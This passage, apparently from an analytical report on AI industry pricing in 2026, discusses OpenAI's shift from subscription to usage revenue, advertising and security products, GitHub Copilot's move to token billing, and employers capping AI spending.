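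The share of OpenAI's revenue that is protected from falling token prices has been shrinking. Consumers brought in 60% of its revenue at the start of the year and about half by the middle, according to 北向牧风. Total run rate grew 20% in July and business run rate grew 32%, so consumer run rate must have grown only about 8–10%. That is still very fast for one month, but OpenAI's growth comes increasingly from customers who pay by use.

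Subscription fees are a poor measure of the value of the work customers do with AI. A lawyer and a student can pay the same $20 a month for ChatGPT, and some employers pay consumer prices for office work. In February, 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products went to personal plans instead of the more profitable business ones, Axios reported from Ramp's data. PitchBook expects AI companies to compete mainly by improving their free versions, which makes paid ones harder to sell. They could also offer larger usage allowances for the same fee. Revenue would hold up, but customers would get part of the savings from cheaper tokens.

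Advertising could become a large business, though its revenue isn't tied to the value of work. OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising is "scaling rapidly", without giving a figure. OpenAI's annual run rate in November was about $12 billion below its internal forecast, and in August advertising was earning only $1 billion a year. OpenAI also competes for advertising money with Google and Meta, which can use their advertising revenue to undercut its token prices. PitchBook estimates that Meta sells Muse Spark near or below the cost of serving it, with advertising covering the difference.

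OpenAI named security as another growing business. It sells security products under the name Daybreak but hasn't published their revenue. Security may be easier to price by value than most AI work, since a company can compare the fee with what a break-in would cost. Access limits also help keep prices up. Park's *Three Labs Cut Frontier Prices in 72 Hours* notes that models with strong hacking abilities, which only approved customers can use, kept their premium prices when Anthropic, Google and Meta cut the prices of other models around 1 September. That advantage will fade if rivals offer similar models under similar restrictions.

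### Higher prices and stricter metering

Some AI companies tried to charge more in the first half of 2026. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, found that the prices of flagship models, which had been falling, had started to rise by May, and that cheap models had become more expensive too. Other companies kept their prices but stopped letting heavy users consume more than they paid for.

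GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, is the clearest case of a move from flat fees to token billing. Under the flat monthly fees, Microsoft reportedly lost more than $20 a month on the average user and as much as $80 on some heavy users. On 1 June 2026 it switched every plan to billing by tokens, 许 reports, so a $19 monthly fee now buys $19 of tokens. Reddit users estimated that a single session with a coding agent could use $30–40 of tokens, more than that plan's monthly allowance. The change shocked users, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026).

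Metering stops those losses, but it ties revenue more closely to token prices. Before the change, a price cut didn't affect what a heavy user paid. Now someone who uses $60 of tokens a month pays $60, or $30 if prices halve and usage stays the same. Microsoft keeps the $19 minimum, but any revenue above that depends on token prices.

Employers responded to higher bills mostly by limiting them. Uber, which spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, now caps spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to Fortune. SemiAnalysis interviewed more than 50 companies and found that most set a hard cap, though the amounts varied widely. It concluded that reports of a pullback were overblown and that companies were still spending heavily. Ramp's figures are weaker, with flat spending in August and September. Caps can explain both findings, because they can hold spending steady at a high level.

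A cap weakens the effect of price changes on revenue in both directions. Like the bank with a fixed AI budget, an Uber employee who always reaches the limit spends the same after a price cut. A price increase would bring in no extra revenue from that employee and would make a cheaper model more attractive, since the same $1,500 would buy more tokens there.

Employers might raise their caps if they saw more value in the results. In an interview covered in 赵's *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*, Friar argued that a company would happily pay $12,000 a year for a tool that lets a $250,000 engineer produce as much as three. Uber's cap allows $18,000, so her figure is realistic. But the output of the two extra engineers would be worth $500,000, and OpenAI would get 2.4% of it.

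Many companies haven't seen gains like that. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 large companies, and 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Customers that don't see savings have little reason to accept prices based on the value of the work.

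Price rises also fail if competitors don't follow. OpenAI raised prices in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic planned to, but both abandoned their increases in the price war. Google's planned increases for its Gemini models in December and January will test whether one company can charge more while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their prices low.
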